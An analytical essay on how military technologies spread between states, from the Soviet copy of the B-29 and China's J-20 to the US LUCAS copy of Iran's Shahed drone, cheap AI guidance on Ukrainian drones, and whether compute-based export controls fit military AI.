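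This case doesn't fit a simple version of Gilli and Gilli's argument, which implies that a machine with 105,000 parts should have been very hard to copy. The Soviets copied it in two years. (Gilli and Gilli give lower component counts for aircraft of that period, perhaps because they count differently.) It helped that the Soviets had complete aircraft to measure and could learn most of what they needed by examining them. They also had a large aircraft industry and a government willing to commit whatever resources the project needed.

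Although the Tu-4 was out of date, it gave the Soviet Union the aircraft it needed to carry an atomic bomb, and one dropped such a bomb in a test in October 1951. The United States built new anti-aircraft missiles and radar-guided guns in response to the Tu-4 and its jet successors. For a capability like this, a follower has to reach a certain level, and it matters little if the leader is further ahead. Copying also modernised Soviet aviation, from design offices to parts suppliers, which Air & Space Forces Magazine considers the Tu-4's most important contribution.

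### China's fighters and the engine problem

When China tried to copy American stealth fighters, it had far more help than Tupolev did. The basic science of stealth was already public. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) notes that a Soviet physicist explained in 1962 how to reduce radar reflections, and that American professors published technical work on stealth from the 1980s. China obtained the wreck of an F-117 that came down over Serbia in 1999. In 2007, 2009 and 2011 Chinese hackers took some fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs for American stealth fighters. China also assembled Russian Su-27 fighters under licence and recruited engineers who had worked for Western aerospace companies.

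China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s, and the J-20 entered service in 2017, about twelve years after its American counterpart, the F-22. It took roughly as long to develop as the F-22 had. By then the United States already had a newer stealth fighter, the F-35. In 2019 Gilli and Gilli judged the J-20 clearly inferior to the F-22, with features that made it easier to see on radar from the sides and rear, and engines too weak to sustain supersonic flight efficiently.

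They also argue that copying saved China little money. They cite estimates of $100–120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22, and put the saving at 14 to 20 per cent, although those prices imply 16 to 30 per cent. The comparison is not very informative, because a follower is supposed to save mainly on research and development, and the price of one aircraft usually excludes most of that cost.

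Their best evidence is the jet engine, which has to survive extreme heat and stress, and in which an error of a tenth of a millimetre can matter. China spent about $22 billion between 2010 and 2015 on an engine for its combat aircraft, and one of the engines blew up in a ground test in 2015. When China built its own version of the Su-27, the Chinese engines reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty hours at one point, while the Russian ones lasted four hundred hours. At the Zhuhai air show in 2018, three of the four J-20s on display flew with Russian engines.

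In RUSI's *Russian and Chinese Combat Air Trends*, published in 2020, Justin Bronk, who studies air power at the British defence think tank, described the J-20A as the first credible stealth fighter built outside the United States. China then had about 50 J-20s and was building around 20 a year. In RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, published in January 2026, Bronk estimates that about 300 had entered service by mid-2025 and that production had reached about 120 a year. At that rate, China builds more J-20s in two years than the 194 F-22s the United States bought in total. Bronk calls the current version technologically mature. These are estimates from open sources, and they are better evidence of how many J-20s China has than of how the J-20 would fare against the F-22.

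China has also begun to do more than copy. In 2025 it flew at least two prototypes of next-generation combat aircraft, and one of them, a very large tailless design with three engines, doesn't look like any American fighter in service. Pilot training has improved too, partly because experienced former Western aircrew have been teaching Chinese pilots. This fits Gilli and Gilli's argument that tacit knowledge passes best face to face, but it also shows that a government can hire the people who have it.

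The J-20's engine still lags. The aircraft has moved from Russian engines to the Chinese WS-10 series, and a more powerful engine, the WS-15, is meant to make its supersonic flight efficient. Newdick (2026), in *China’s Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut*, identified WS-10 engines on the upgraded J-20As that rehearsed for the Zhuhai show on 4 December 2026, and reports that nobody outside China knows how many aircraft have the WS-15. The newer engine may still have problems, or the air force may find the latest WS-10 good enough. Chinese state media are more confident. Li (2026), in *China’s state media gives key details on China’s upgraded J-20A, J-20S stealth*, quotes a commentator who says the domestic engines already in use allow sustained supersonic cruising, and the article presents the J-20 as a shift "from follower to leader".

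Gilli and Gilli seem right about the time and effort required. They argued that China could not catch up quickly at a fraction of the cost, which is consistent with a twenty-year programme with very large budgets. They did not claim that China was bound to fail, and a prediction of a lasting gap would seem too pessimistic. Complexity delays followers but does not make the leader's superiority permanent, and a follower may come out of the process able to design for itself.

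### What a follower gets when it copies an AI model

E-International Relations' *Technology and Military Diffusion* describes a common view that software spreads easily because it takes little capital to produce. Fighter software is a strong counterexample, since it is among the hardest parts of the aircraft to get right. The two claims can both be true, because software that is hard to write can still be easy to copy. The same distinction matters for AI.

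Having many complex parts makes a technology harder to copy only if the copier has to remake them. Tupolev's engineers had to find out what each part was made of and then manufacture it. A leading AI model has billions of weights, far more than an aircraft has components, and they depend on one another in ways that even its developers don't fully understand. But a computer can duplicate the weights file exactly without anyone knowing what a single weight does. The copy performs as well as the original when run in the same way, so it has no equivalent of the J-20's weak engines. In this respect, AI models are easier to copy than the technology that Gerschenkron's followers borrowed.

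The follower still has to obtain the model's weights and the chips to run it. Distillation removes the need for the weights, but it requires substantial training and may lose some of the original model's ability.

Building the next leading model is closer to building the jet engine. The scaling laws and the Chinchilla recipe are published, as the physics of stealth was. But a laboratory still has to choose and clean its data, keep a training run stable across thousands of chips for weeks, and recognise early which experiments are worth scaling up, and some of that knowledge is surely tacit. It also needs an industrial base of chips, power and data centres. Export controls might hold it back here, as inaccurate milling machines held back Soviet propellers. Farley noted that Gilli and Gilli leave such legal barriers out of their account.

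The comparison with engines probably overstates how slowly the skill will spread. An AI laboratory can try an idea on a small model in days, while an engine maker may have to build a part and wait for it to fail. AI researchers also publish a great deal and change employers. Language models can now produce working software on their own, which they could not do when Gilli and Gilli wrote in 2019 that AI could only complement the intuition of experienced engineers. Unlike a captured bomber, a copied model can now help a follower build its successor.

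On the other hand, followers learn very little by copying a file. Soviet industry became far more capable through the Tu-4 project because it had to remake every part. A laboratory that downloads a model can use it the same afternoon without getting any better at training one. It can adapt the model cheaply and study how it was put together, but when the leader releases something better, the laboratory has to find another file to copy or learn to train its own model.

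That dependence seriously handicaps a great power competing to have the best model, but it matters much less to a group that wants help with a pathogen. Such a group's position is closer to that of the Soviet Union in 1947, when an ageing bomber design was good enough to carry an atomic bomb.

Using a model inside a weapon brings back much of the old difficulty. Gilli and Gilli expected states to need heavy investment and long trial and error to integrate AI into their weapon systems. A copied file doesn't come with the radar, the missile or the test range, and the army has to make the model work with all of them. Integration mistakes could be as hard to find as faults in a fighter's flight software.

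## When have strong states copied weaker ones?

Germany, the Soviet Union and China copied weapons from the leading power of their day. It is less common for the leading power to copy a weaker state, but on 28 February 2026 the United States attacked Iran with a drone it had copied from Iran's own Shahed-136. Horowitz and Kahn (2026) call the American interest in the Shahed "unusual and, in some respects, unprecedented" in their *Foreign Affairs* article *Iran's Drone Advantage*.

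By Horowitz and Kahn's account, the US military has built and fielded its own version of a foreign capability only a handful of times in 80 years. American scientists hunted for the wrecks of Soviet aircraft and bought Chinese equipment through third parties, but usually to learn how to defeat these systems. Horowitz and Kahn name only one earlier case of copying, a bridge from the 1970s, so their claim is an informed judgement rather than a count. It also covers only the United States, and Britain had copied an Indian weapon long before.

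### Rockets, a flying bomb and a bridge

In the late eighteenth century the south Indian kingdom of Mysore had better war rockets than any European army. *Rockets in Mysore and Britain, 1750-1850 A.D.* (Narasimha, 1985) traces the advantage to the casing. Mysore's makers packed their gunpowder into tubes of hammered iron, which withstood higher pressure than the pasteboard or wood used in Europe and so gave the rocket more thrust and a longer range. In April 1799 rockets and musket fire broke up a night attack by Colonel Arthur Wellesley, the future Duke of Wellington. But the rockets were too inaccurate to save Mysore's ruler, Tipu Sultan, who died when the British stormed his capital a month later.

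The British shipped several of Mysore's rocket cases home for study. William Congreve began experimenting in 1801 or 1802 with the biggest fireworks on sale in London, which flew less than half as far as Mysore's rockets. At the Royal Arsenal in Woolwich, he compared propellants, applied Newton's laws to the rocket's motion and standardised its construction. Britain had made 13,109 rockets by August 1806. That October, its navy fired more than 2,000 of them at Boulogne in about half an hour and set fire to the town.

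Congreve also calculated that a rocket cost £1 1s 11d, while the equivalent mortar round cost £1 2s 7d, not counting the mortar. He increased the range too, though it is unclear by how much, because his rockets reached 3,000 yards by 1817 but accounts of Mysore's vary from 1,000 yards to a mile and a half. Narasimha concludes that Mysore had the better product in 1799 but that Britain had a better way of developing products, because Indian manufacture was still a craft. Britain had no modern rocket of its own when it conquered Mysore, so the copy played no part in that victory.

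The United States copied Germany's V-1 flying bomb much faster. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with a one-ton warhead, and Germany began firing it at England in June 1944. Parsch (2003) writes in *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* that the US Army Air Forces inspected a crashed V-1 in July and decided within weeks to mass-produce an exact copy, the JB-2. The first test flight came in October. According to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Republic/Ford JB-2 Loon (V-1 Buzz Bomb)* page, American factories built 1,000 JB-2s, none of which saw combat.

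Germany was losing the war by then, but it was not technically backward. Flying bombs were not new to Americans, because the United States had built one during the First World War, as Mailes points out in *Flashback*, a history of the JB-2 programme. The main benefit of the copy was experience. The programme gave the Air Force a start in guided missiles, and its launching ramps developed into the rocket-sled tracks engineers later used to test equipment at high speed.

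The bridge in Horowitz and Kahn's article was also Soviet in origin. The Soviet army introduced a folding pontoon bridge, the PMP, in 1961, and American engineers designed their own from photographs and drawings of it (Roads & Bridges, *BRIDGES '96*, 2000). Trucks drop folded sections into the river, where they open by themselves and small boats push them into line. According to the U.S. Army Engineer School's magazine *The Engineer* (1976), a 400-foot bridge took one hour to build, compared with up to six with the older equipment.

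The copied pontoon bridge was a success, and American troops used one to cross into Bosnia in the winter of 1995–96. Schulze's *The NATO Ribbon Bridge Family* dates its entry into US service to 1976, fifteen years after the original. The design was simple, so difficulty understanding it does not explain the delay.

The American cases are weak examples of reverse diffusion because the Soviet Union was a superpower and Germany had recently been one of the strongest states in the world. Mysore is a better example, and the Shahed is better still because Iran is much poorer than the United States and has spent decades under sanctions.

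### How the Shahed became the LUCAS

The Shahed-136 is a one-way attack drone, which flies to its target and explodes there. In The Conversation's *The US is using repurposed Iranian drone technology to attack Iran* (2026), Arun Dawson of RUSI describes it as 3.5 metres long and made of foam and plywood, with a 50-horsepower piston engine that sounds like a moped. It carries 40 to 50 kg of explosive more than a thousand miles at about 115 miles an hour, using satellite navigation to follow a route set before launch.

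Iran has worked on this kind of drone since the 1980s, and sanctions pushed it towards weapons it could make at home. The smaller Shahed-131 was first used in combat in September 2019, in an attack on a Saudi oil refinery. Dawson also mentions reports that Israeli technology inspired the Shahed drones. If those reports are right, Iran had already borrowed from a more advanced state when such states began borrowing from it.

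Russia was the first strong state to copy Iran's Shahed drone. It bought Shaheds in 2022, soon after invading Ukraine, and Iran then supplied the technology for Russia to build its own version, the Geran-2. Horowitz and Kahn report that Russia launched about 130 Shahed-type drones a week in March 2024 and more than 1,100 a week six months later. Russia says it aims to produce up to 1,000 Geran-2s a day in 2026.

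The United States had nothing comparable. The Switchblade 600, which the Pentagon rushed to Ukraine in 2022, could cost $120,000 and had a range of under 60 miles. American planners had thought of one-way drones as a supplement to artillery rather than a cheap substitute for cruise missiles.

American forces made covert efforts to capture Shaheds for study. FlightGlobal reports that SpektreWorks, a small company in Arizona, copied one that Ukrainian forces had recovered. The copy, the FLM 136, began as a target for American crews to practise shooting down Shaheds. The company then adapted it into a weapon, the Low-Cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS).

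LUCAS went from concept to readiness in about 18 months, while the average American weapon takes six years. The US command for the Middle East announced its first squadron in December 2025, in CENTCOM's *U.S. Launches One-Way-Attack Drone Force in the Middle East* (2025). The same command confirmed the drone's first combat use on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the American and Israeli attack on Iran. (Dawson writes that American forces may already have used it in Caracas on 3 January, during the capture of Venezuela's president.)

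The 18 months understate the delay because they are counted only from when the Pentagon decided it wanted such a weapon. Iran introduced the Shahed-136 in 2022, so more than three years passed before an American unit had a copy, and the Pentagon spent most of that time deciding to copy it.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads the command, said the Americans had taken the Iranian design and "made them better". Őzkan, who researches military effectiveness at the University of Cincinnati, quotes the remark as a sign that even the most advanced militaries learn from weaker opponents. LUCAS is smaller than the Shahed and similarly priced, and whether it is better depends on the job. Published figures for the FLM 136 give a payload of up to 18 kg, less than half the Shahed's, and a range of 400 to 500 miles. The War Zone's *American Shahed-136 Clones Sent To Middle East Have Satellite Datalinks, Swarming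 Capabilities* describes a version with a satellite link, and Dawson notes a camera in the nose. The link lets an operator send the drone to a new target in flight, which most Shaheds don't allow.

### Russia copies a practice

Russia also copied Ukraine's use of small commercial quadcopters, which involved hardly any new hardware. *Learning on the Fly* (Chávez, 2023) describes how Ukrainian soldiers used them to watch Russian troops and correct artillery fire. The day after the invasion, Ukraine's defence ministry asked citizens to donate their hobby drones. Units were free to change tactics on their own, and they could afford to lose a quadcopter because it cost about as much as a small supply of ammunition.

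Russia had more advanced drones but used them cautiously, because it had few and could not easily replace them. It reportedly had only 20 Orion combat drones at the start of 2021. Its officers had seen small drones used in Syria and eastern Ukraine, and officials had discussed buying quadcopters before the war, but the army did not change how it fought.

The change came about four months into the war, driven by Russian frontline soldiers who bought quadcopters with their own money and complained online about the generals who ignored their requests. One official, after meeting soldiers from the front, compared the troops to "blind kittens". Separatists in Donetsk had already set up a school for drone pilots in May 2022. By October the state-owned arms maker Almaz-Antey was starting large-scale production of a quadcopter that soldiers could convert for combat.

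Kerry Chávez and Ori Swed call this kind of copying the "emulation of the underdog", a phrase Őzkan also applies to the Shahed. Russia's experience fits Horowitz's argument that organisation can hold back a state that has the money. Any Russian officer could have bought a quadcopter in a shop, but the army's view of aircraft as scarce and valuable held it back until heavy losses changed that view.

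### Cheap weapons that hit what they aim at

Horowitz calls what these drones make possible "precise mass". *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, a March 2026 analysis by Horowitz and Kahn for the Council on Foreign Relations, describes an era in which both states and armed groups can field large numbers of cheap precision weapons and sensors, at short and long range.

Countries could mass-produce cheap weapons long before they could make them precise. Germany made more than 30,000 V-1s, which were quick and inexpensive to build, but only about half fell within eight miles of their targets. They could terrorise London but not reliably hit a particular building in it. Precision weapons came later and were expensive, so armies used them sparingly.

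Satellite navigation is no longer expensive, largely because civilian buyers paid for the improvements. Davis (2025), in *Drones and the Changing Character of War*, calculates that a receiver now costs 0.13 per cent of what the US Army's portable model cost in 1980. In today's dollars, the old model cost as much as a typical house in Mississippi. Demand for phones lowered the price of cameras and other sensors in the same way. A country under sanctions can't buy a stealth bomber, but such parts are sold all over the world.

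### What $800 million buys

The *Foreign Affairs* article makes the economic case by comparing the LUCAS drone with the Tomahawk missile. The United States had reportedly fired about 400 Tomahawks in the war with Iran, at a cost of some $800 million, or $2 million each. The same money would buy about 23,000 LUCAS drones at $35,000 each.

Horowitz and Kahn write that the Tomahawks were fired to intercept Iranian drones and other projectiles. This is almost certainly a mistake, because the Tomahawk is a cruise missile for striking surface targets, mainly on land. The missiles may have hit drone launchers or stores, but they did not shoot down drones in flight. The $800 million therefore doesn't show what it costs to defend against Shaheds. It can still be used to compare two ways of attacking a ground target, which is a fairer test of LUCAS.

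The raw count overstates the drone's advantage, because a Tomahawk carries a far larger warhead, in the thousand-pound class (about 450 kg). Defenders also shoot down many drones, and Ukraine has intercepted about 80 per cent of Russia's Shaheds. The table applies that rate to the drones and assumes that every Tomahawk gets through, which favours the Tomahawk. The last column shows a hypothetical drone with the LUCAS's price and a Shahed-sized warhead of 45 kg.

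| For $800 million | Tomahawk | LUCAS, 18 kg | Drone with 45 kg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons bought | 400 | 22,900 | 22,900 |
| Weapons that get through | 400 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| Payload delivered | 180 tonnes | 82 tonnes | 206 tonnes |

LUCAS reaches more than eleven times as many targets as the Tomahawks but delivers less than half the weight of explosive. The Shahed-sized drone reaches more targets and also delivers slightly more explosive. If defenders stopped more than about 54 per cent of the Tomahawks, LUCAS would deliver more explosive too. The comparison also depends on the price of LUCAS, which FlightGlobal has put at under $55,000 rather than $35,000. At $55,000 each, the same money buys about 14,500 drones, of which 2,900 would get through.

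Accuracy narrows the gap further. Horowitz and Kahn write that a Shahed will hit its target unless it is shot down, but Dawson adds that it first has to overcome jamming of its satellite navigation. If jamming made half the surviving LUCAS drones miss, about 2,300 would still hit, nearly six times the number of Tomahawks.

A commander can't choose a weapon from these totals alone. Twenty-five small warheads can't replace one large one against a deep bunker, while a 450 kg warhead is wasted on a parked truck or a radar dish. LUCAS also has to take off within 400 to 500 miles of its target, which is easier around the Persian Gulf than in the Pacific. It makes sense as a way to save Tomahawks for the targets that need them, as Horowitz and Kahn recommend.

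Their stronger argument is about supply. The 400 missiles the Pentagon fired in the first ten days or so of the war were about a tenth of the American stock. It receives only about 100 new ones a year, so replacing them would take four years at that rate, whatever the price.

Shooting down drones costs more than building them. A Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million, as much as 114 drones, and even the Coyote, a cheaper alternative, costs $125,000 each. These ratios can mislead, because a defender compares the cost of an interceptor with the value of the power station or barracks it protects, not with the cost of the drone. A $4 million missile that saves a $100 million radar is worth firing. But defenders can also run out of interceptors. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, and Zakaria reports in *Iran and the new arithmetic of war* that the United Arab Emirates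 alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days.

### How much the drones achieved

Iran fired thousands of drones at Israel, the Gulf states and American bases in the weeks after the first strikes. In the first week, drones made up about 71 per cent of recorded strikes on Gulf states. Defenders shot most of them down, but the rest did serious damage, and one attack killed six American service members. Drones struck American radar systems, the US embassy in Saudi Arabia, and buildings in Bahrain, Kuwait and the Emirates. Vox's *How Iran's cheap drones are changing warfare* also reports damage to oil and gas facilities in three countries.

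Vox also reports that after three weeks the United States had destroyed Iranian ballistic missile sites and much of Iran's navy. The Shaheds did not protect Iran, but they made the war more expensive for its enemies. That may be enough for a state that hopes to outlast a stronger attacker, though it is a much smaller achievement than winning.

There is less evidence on LUCAS, the American copy. Army Technology notes that official details of its combat use remain limited. The United States has proved with LUCAS that it can build and launch such a drone quickly, but the evidence for the drone's effect on Iran is still mostly the Pentagon's own statements.

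*The drone revolution*, an academic comparison of recent conflicts, finds that cheap drones don't decide a conventional war between two industrial armies. Russia and Ukraine both use them in enormous numbers, and Russia's use largely mirrors Ukraine's. Drones have transformed the fighting, but each side has adapted to the other, and drones haven't brought either army victory.

Yemen is the main example on the other side. The Houthis, an armed movement with no air force, carried out more than 350 drone strikes and about 1,000 rocket and missile attacks between 2015 and 2022, many of them deep inside Saudi Arabia. The Saudis, who had intervened to defeat the Houthis, agreed to a truce in 2022 and restored relations with Iran in 2023, and the New York Times reported that an Iranian promise to stop the attacks was decisive. *The drone revolution* calls the drones a "magic bullet" for the Houthis.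 That seems too strong, given the missiles and a ground war that had long been deadlocked. Still, by 2022 nearly 90 per cent of the strikes used drones. The Saudis were also fighting a war they could choose to leave, and a government fighting for its survival would have put up with much more.

The Houthis also depended on Iran for the more sophisticated parts. Cheap weapons spread power more widely than expensive ones, but a poor group may still need a state's support.

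### Does copying restore the lead?

Under sanctions, Iran developed a useful class of weapon that the world's richest military lacked. This is evidence against the assumption that leaders get each capability first, and stronger evidence against the assumption that military advantage comes only from the most capable systems. The original Shahed had a piston engine and flew a preset route, neither of which requires a large data centre, so controls on AI chips could not have stopped Iran from building it, though they might affect later drones with AI guidance.

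The evidence can also be read as favoring strong states. Once the United States decided it wanted a version of Iran's weapon, it had one, LUCAS, in 18 months, and it has far more money and industry than Iran. Horowitz and Kahn believe that, given the investment, it could match Russia's planned output within months. They compare LUCAS to the Liberty ships of the Second World War, which eighteen shipyards built to a common design. No single company owns the LUCAS design, so the Pentagon could likewise give it to many manufacturers. On this reading, the inventor has an advantage for a few years and then faces its own weapon in larger numbers. Britain similarly produced Congreve's rockets by the thousand.

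Russia has gone some way towards proving this, but the United States has not. In March 2026 Horowitz and Kahn could not establish how many LUCAS drones American factories could make, and they put spending on precise mass at less than 0.5 per cent of the US defence budget. Dawson cites a Pentagon goal of 340,000 "comparable" drones by early 2028. At $35,000 each, those would cost about $12 billion, well above the $7.7 billion that Horowitz and Kahn want the Pentagon to spend on such weapons, so most of the drones will probably be smaller and cheaper.

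Even a huge American stock of copied strike drones would restore only part of the lead. The drones let the United States hit Iran cheaply, but they don't stop Iran from hitting American bases just as cheaply, and the richer side has more radars, refineries and aircraft worth hitting. To regain its old advantage, the United States would need a cheap defence, and it is still learning how to build one from a weaker state, having asked Ukraine for help in shooting down Shaheds days into the war.

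## How much military AI needs large amounts of compute?

Unlike the original Shahed, many of the drones now flying over Ukraine carry some AI, but it runs on a circuit board that can cost less than $100. If most military AI is like this, the first and fifth premises of compute-based nonproliferation are doubtful, because a dangerous capability would not need much compute and an army could gain an advantage without the most capable models.

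In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy is badly aimed for this reason. The title refers to large language models, the general-purpose kind behind ChatGPT, and the "mirage" is the belief that an AI system is dangerous in proportion to the compute used to train it. Gupta and Reddie think this belief took hold partly because it suits regulators, who can count chips and license shipments but can't easily measure what an army intends to do with a model. Controls with compute thresholds set for large language models therefore miss small systems that do one military task well.

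Gupta and Reddie also make a political complaint, that the thresholds were easy to bargain away because no rule ever defined "weaponisation". In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a broad rule on exports of chips and model weights. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw the rule, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomacy. Gupta and Reddie would define weaponisation by intent and demonstrated capability, test systems on specific tasks, and use the results to set export thresholds. They would keep thresholds as a tool, and they don't claim that compute is irrelevant.

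### Guidance on a cheap chip

Their first example is Ukraine, whose forces use models with millions of weights, about a thousandth as many as the smallest LLMs. These run on Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer about one-fourteenth as powerful as the H200, an Nvidia data-centre chip. The source is *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. It links the Jetson Orin to the Vector, a reconnaissance drone of which Ukraine has more than 500. Expendable strike drones often use less powerful computers. According to Ukraine's Arms Monitor, the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law builds its bomb-dropping module around a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer popular with hobbyists.

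The same company's TFL-1 module guides first-person-view (FPV) drones, small quadcopters that a pilot steers by watching live video, through the last few hundred metres of flight, where they often fail. Russian jammers cover an area 200 to 300 metres around valuable equipment, and hills or buildings can block the radio signal. With TFL-1, the pilot finds the target on the screen and flips a switch about 500 metres away. One algorithm then follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. A small neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline as it moves. Because the drone locks on before it reaches the jamming, losing the signal matters much less. A newer version that DroneXL (2026) described in July can lock on from 1,000 metres, but a person still finds the target and commits to the strike.

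The module's software fits on a cheap chip because the pilot has already judged whether a tank is worth attacking or already wrecked. The software only has to keep one shape in view and steer. A network of 10 million weights, stored at one byte each, fills 10 megabytes, while a language model of 10 billion weights fills 10 gigabytes. Training also takes little compute, because developers start from free vision models and retrain them on small sets of images. A team in Ukraine's defence ministry found that several specialised models analysed drone footage more accurately than one comprehensive model.

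Carnegie AI Safety's *LLM-Powered Drones Could Reverse the "Democratization of Warfare"* puts the module's price at $150 to $620, while UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* puts it below $100. A complete drone with TFL-1 sells for about $480 on a Ukrainian defence marketplace, so the $620 figure may include extra equipment.

### Does the guidance work?

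Based on interviews with Ukrainian officials, soldiers and manufacturers, CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate of drone strikes from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. A strike counts as successful if the drone lands within a reasonable radius, which may not be enough to destroy a tank. DroneXL's *Ukraine’s AI Drone Revolution Hits Hardware Reality* (2025) cites preliminary data from one brigade that show a similar rise, from 20 to 80 per cent. But frontline commanders describe mixed results, according to a *Forbes* report summarised by Euromaidan Press (2025), and Defence Matters' *Ukraine’s low-cost ‘fire-and-forget’ kit brings autonomy to the FPV battlefield* notes the lack of published independent tests.

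The most useful figure comes from Ukraine's Nemesis brigade, because the brigade is a buyer rather than a seller and used the system in combat. TFL-1 had hit ten targets out of ten in early trials. The brigade then bought 100 modules and reported a success rate of about 50 per cent in the first 20 combat uses, according to UAS Vision. The sample is so small that ten hits in twenty would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 27 to 73 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level.

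Guidance therefore probably raises the success rate above the 10 to 15 per cent that frontline operators described to CSIS as typical. It may add little for highly skilled pilots, who reach 30 to 50 per cent without it. The cost per hit follows the same pattern. *Ukraine’s Drone Ecosystem and the Defence of Europe* (Matlack, Schwartz and Gill, 2025) gives $500 as the usual price of an FPV drone, excluding labour. At a 15 per cent success rate, each hit costs about $3,300 in drones. With a $100 module and a 50 per cent success rate, it costs $1,200, and even with a $620 module it costs only $2,240. But a skilled pilot who hits 40 per cent of the time without guidance spends $1,250 per hit. The module mainly helps by letting an ordinary soldier perform like a skilled pilot, after training that CSIS says takes between 30 minutes and a day. In Horowitz's terms, it reduces both the organisational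 and the financial cost of adoption.

Drones were already doing most of the damage before this guidance became common. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, attributes about 80 per cent of battlefield casualties in Ukraine to them. Ukraine ordered only 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, half a per cent of the nearly two million it built that year, and Trench Art dates large-scale use of AI targeting on FPV drones to 2025. Human pilots with cheap hardware therefore did much of the killing. This is strong evidence against the fifth premise, but weaker evidence about military AI.

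Sanctions have not kept Russia from using similar guidance. The Institute for the Study of War reports that in May 2025 Russian developers announced serial production of the Tyuvik, a light attack drone with its own target-homing system. Steckler (2026) writes in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* that Russia gets Jetson computers for its drones through grey-market suppliers. These small boards are much easier to smuggle than the contents of a data centre.

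Cheap drones depend on a concentrated supply chain, much of it in China. China has banned sales of key drone and electronic components to Ukraine, and Steckler warns that the United States could not mass-produce autonomous drones without replacements for Chinese parts, and that those replacements don't yet exist. A government could therefore restrict the supply of these drones, but China is best placed to do so, and it is the main target of American chip controls.

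### A dataset of destroyers

Gupta and Reddie's other example is Zhousidun, a set of 608 pictures of American and allied warships that Berkeley researchers found on a public website in August 2023. The name is the Chinese nickname for Aegis, the US Navy's air and missile defence system. The pictures were mostly press photographs and Google Earth screenshots, with boxes drawn around each ship's radars and missile launchers. Academic work in this field usually labels whole ships, so labelling the radars and launchers suggests a military purpose.

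Gupta, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Source Assessments of AI Capabilities*, used the pictures to train YOLOv8, a free and widely used program for finding objects in images. The trained model scored 0.926 on the dataset's own test pictures, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards finding every object and penalises false alarms. They then built a computer-generated scene of a destroyer at sea, viewed from the angles a drone or satellite might have, and the score fell to 0.45. The model found 26 per cent of the radars and launchers, although 87 per cent of its detections were correct. From satellite-like angles it found 18 per cent.

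The training took too little compute for any plausible threshold to cover it. Assuming 5 × 10¹¹ operations for each picture and 300 passes through the whole set, the total is about 10¹⁷ operations, a hundred-millionth of the EU's threshold.

But Gupta and colleagues concluded that the model had limited value for real targeting and that no military was likely to field it. They thought a small number of real images could make it a powerful detector. This suggests that the obstacle is a lack of good warship pictures rather than a lack of chips, and a navy has better ways of getting such pictures than a student does. Finding a ship in a large ocean is also a harder problem, and Gupta and colleagues describe it as unsolved.

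*The LLM Mirage* presents Zhousidun as made to train a model for targeting ships. In their 2024 paper, Gupta and colleagues were less confident about the dataset's purpose and could not tell whether its maker was a navy scientist, a university researcher or an undergraduate. Zhousidun shows how little compute the task takes, but it is weak evidence that China has such a weapon.

### Where leading models matter

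Both examples involve recognizing a known shape in a picture. Armies also have to read reports, choose targets, plan operations and break into computer networks, and large general models are more useful for these tasks. The clearest case is the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran.

Maven began in 2017 and at first relied mainly on computer vision, a narrow kind of AI that recognises objects in images. More recently it added leading language models, including Anthropic's Claude. Steckler cites figures from an official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses American satellite imagery. Staff had processed fewer than 100 targets a day, computer vision raised this to 1,000, and Claude to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of the war.

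These figures support the case for large models, but less strongly than they seem to. Computer vision, the older and narrower technology, brought at least a tenfold improvement, while the language model brought a fivefold one. The strikes averaged about 340 a day, well within what computer vision alone had made possible. Speed might still have mattered on the busiest days or against mobile launchers. Steckler thinks faster targeting has neither brought strategic success nor changed how America fights, and he compares the number of targets with the number of bombs dropped on Vietnam.

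People also disagree about whether the system made the war more dangerous for civilians. One American strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026). The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026) reports that Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike.

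Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute argues more generally that if language models are too unreliable to control a weapon, they are also too unreliable to advise the person who controls it. The models make things up and handle unfamiliar situations badly, and the people who are supposed to check them tend to accept what they suggest. If Khlaaf is right, an army that bought a lot of compute to run these models could end up making worse decisions, and making them faster.

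By a rough calculation, such targeting would take about 300 H100 chips. Suppose the model uses 500 billion weights for each token, at two operations per weight, and processes a million tokens of reports and reasoning for each target. Five thousand targets a day would then take 5 × 10²¹ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at peak and perhaps a fifth of that in practice, which is about 1.7 × 10¹⁹ a day. The true number of chips could easily be ten times higher or lower, but even 3,000 would be far fewer than the tens of thousands used to train a leading model. A militia would struggle to obtain and house that many, but a determined middle-sized state might not. Such a state would have more trouble getting a model as good as Claude, though a published or stolen copy would solve that problem.

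Cyber operations are probably the best case for the first premise. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw may have to search millions of lines of code, and can run hundreds of copies of a model at once to try different approaches. More compute allows more attempts, and a stronger model wastes fewer of them. Gupta and Reddie list finding such flaws and designing new pathogens among the capabilities that should count as weaponised, though they want regulators to test how much compute each one takes. They may be right that small systems are dangerous, but large ones can be dangerous too. Open-weight models also catch up in this field, after a delay that the research group Epoch AI estimated at six to seven months in October 2026.

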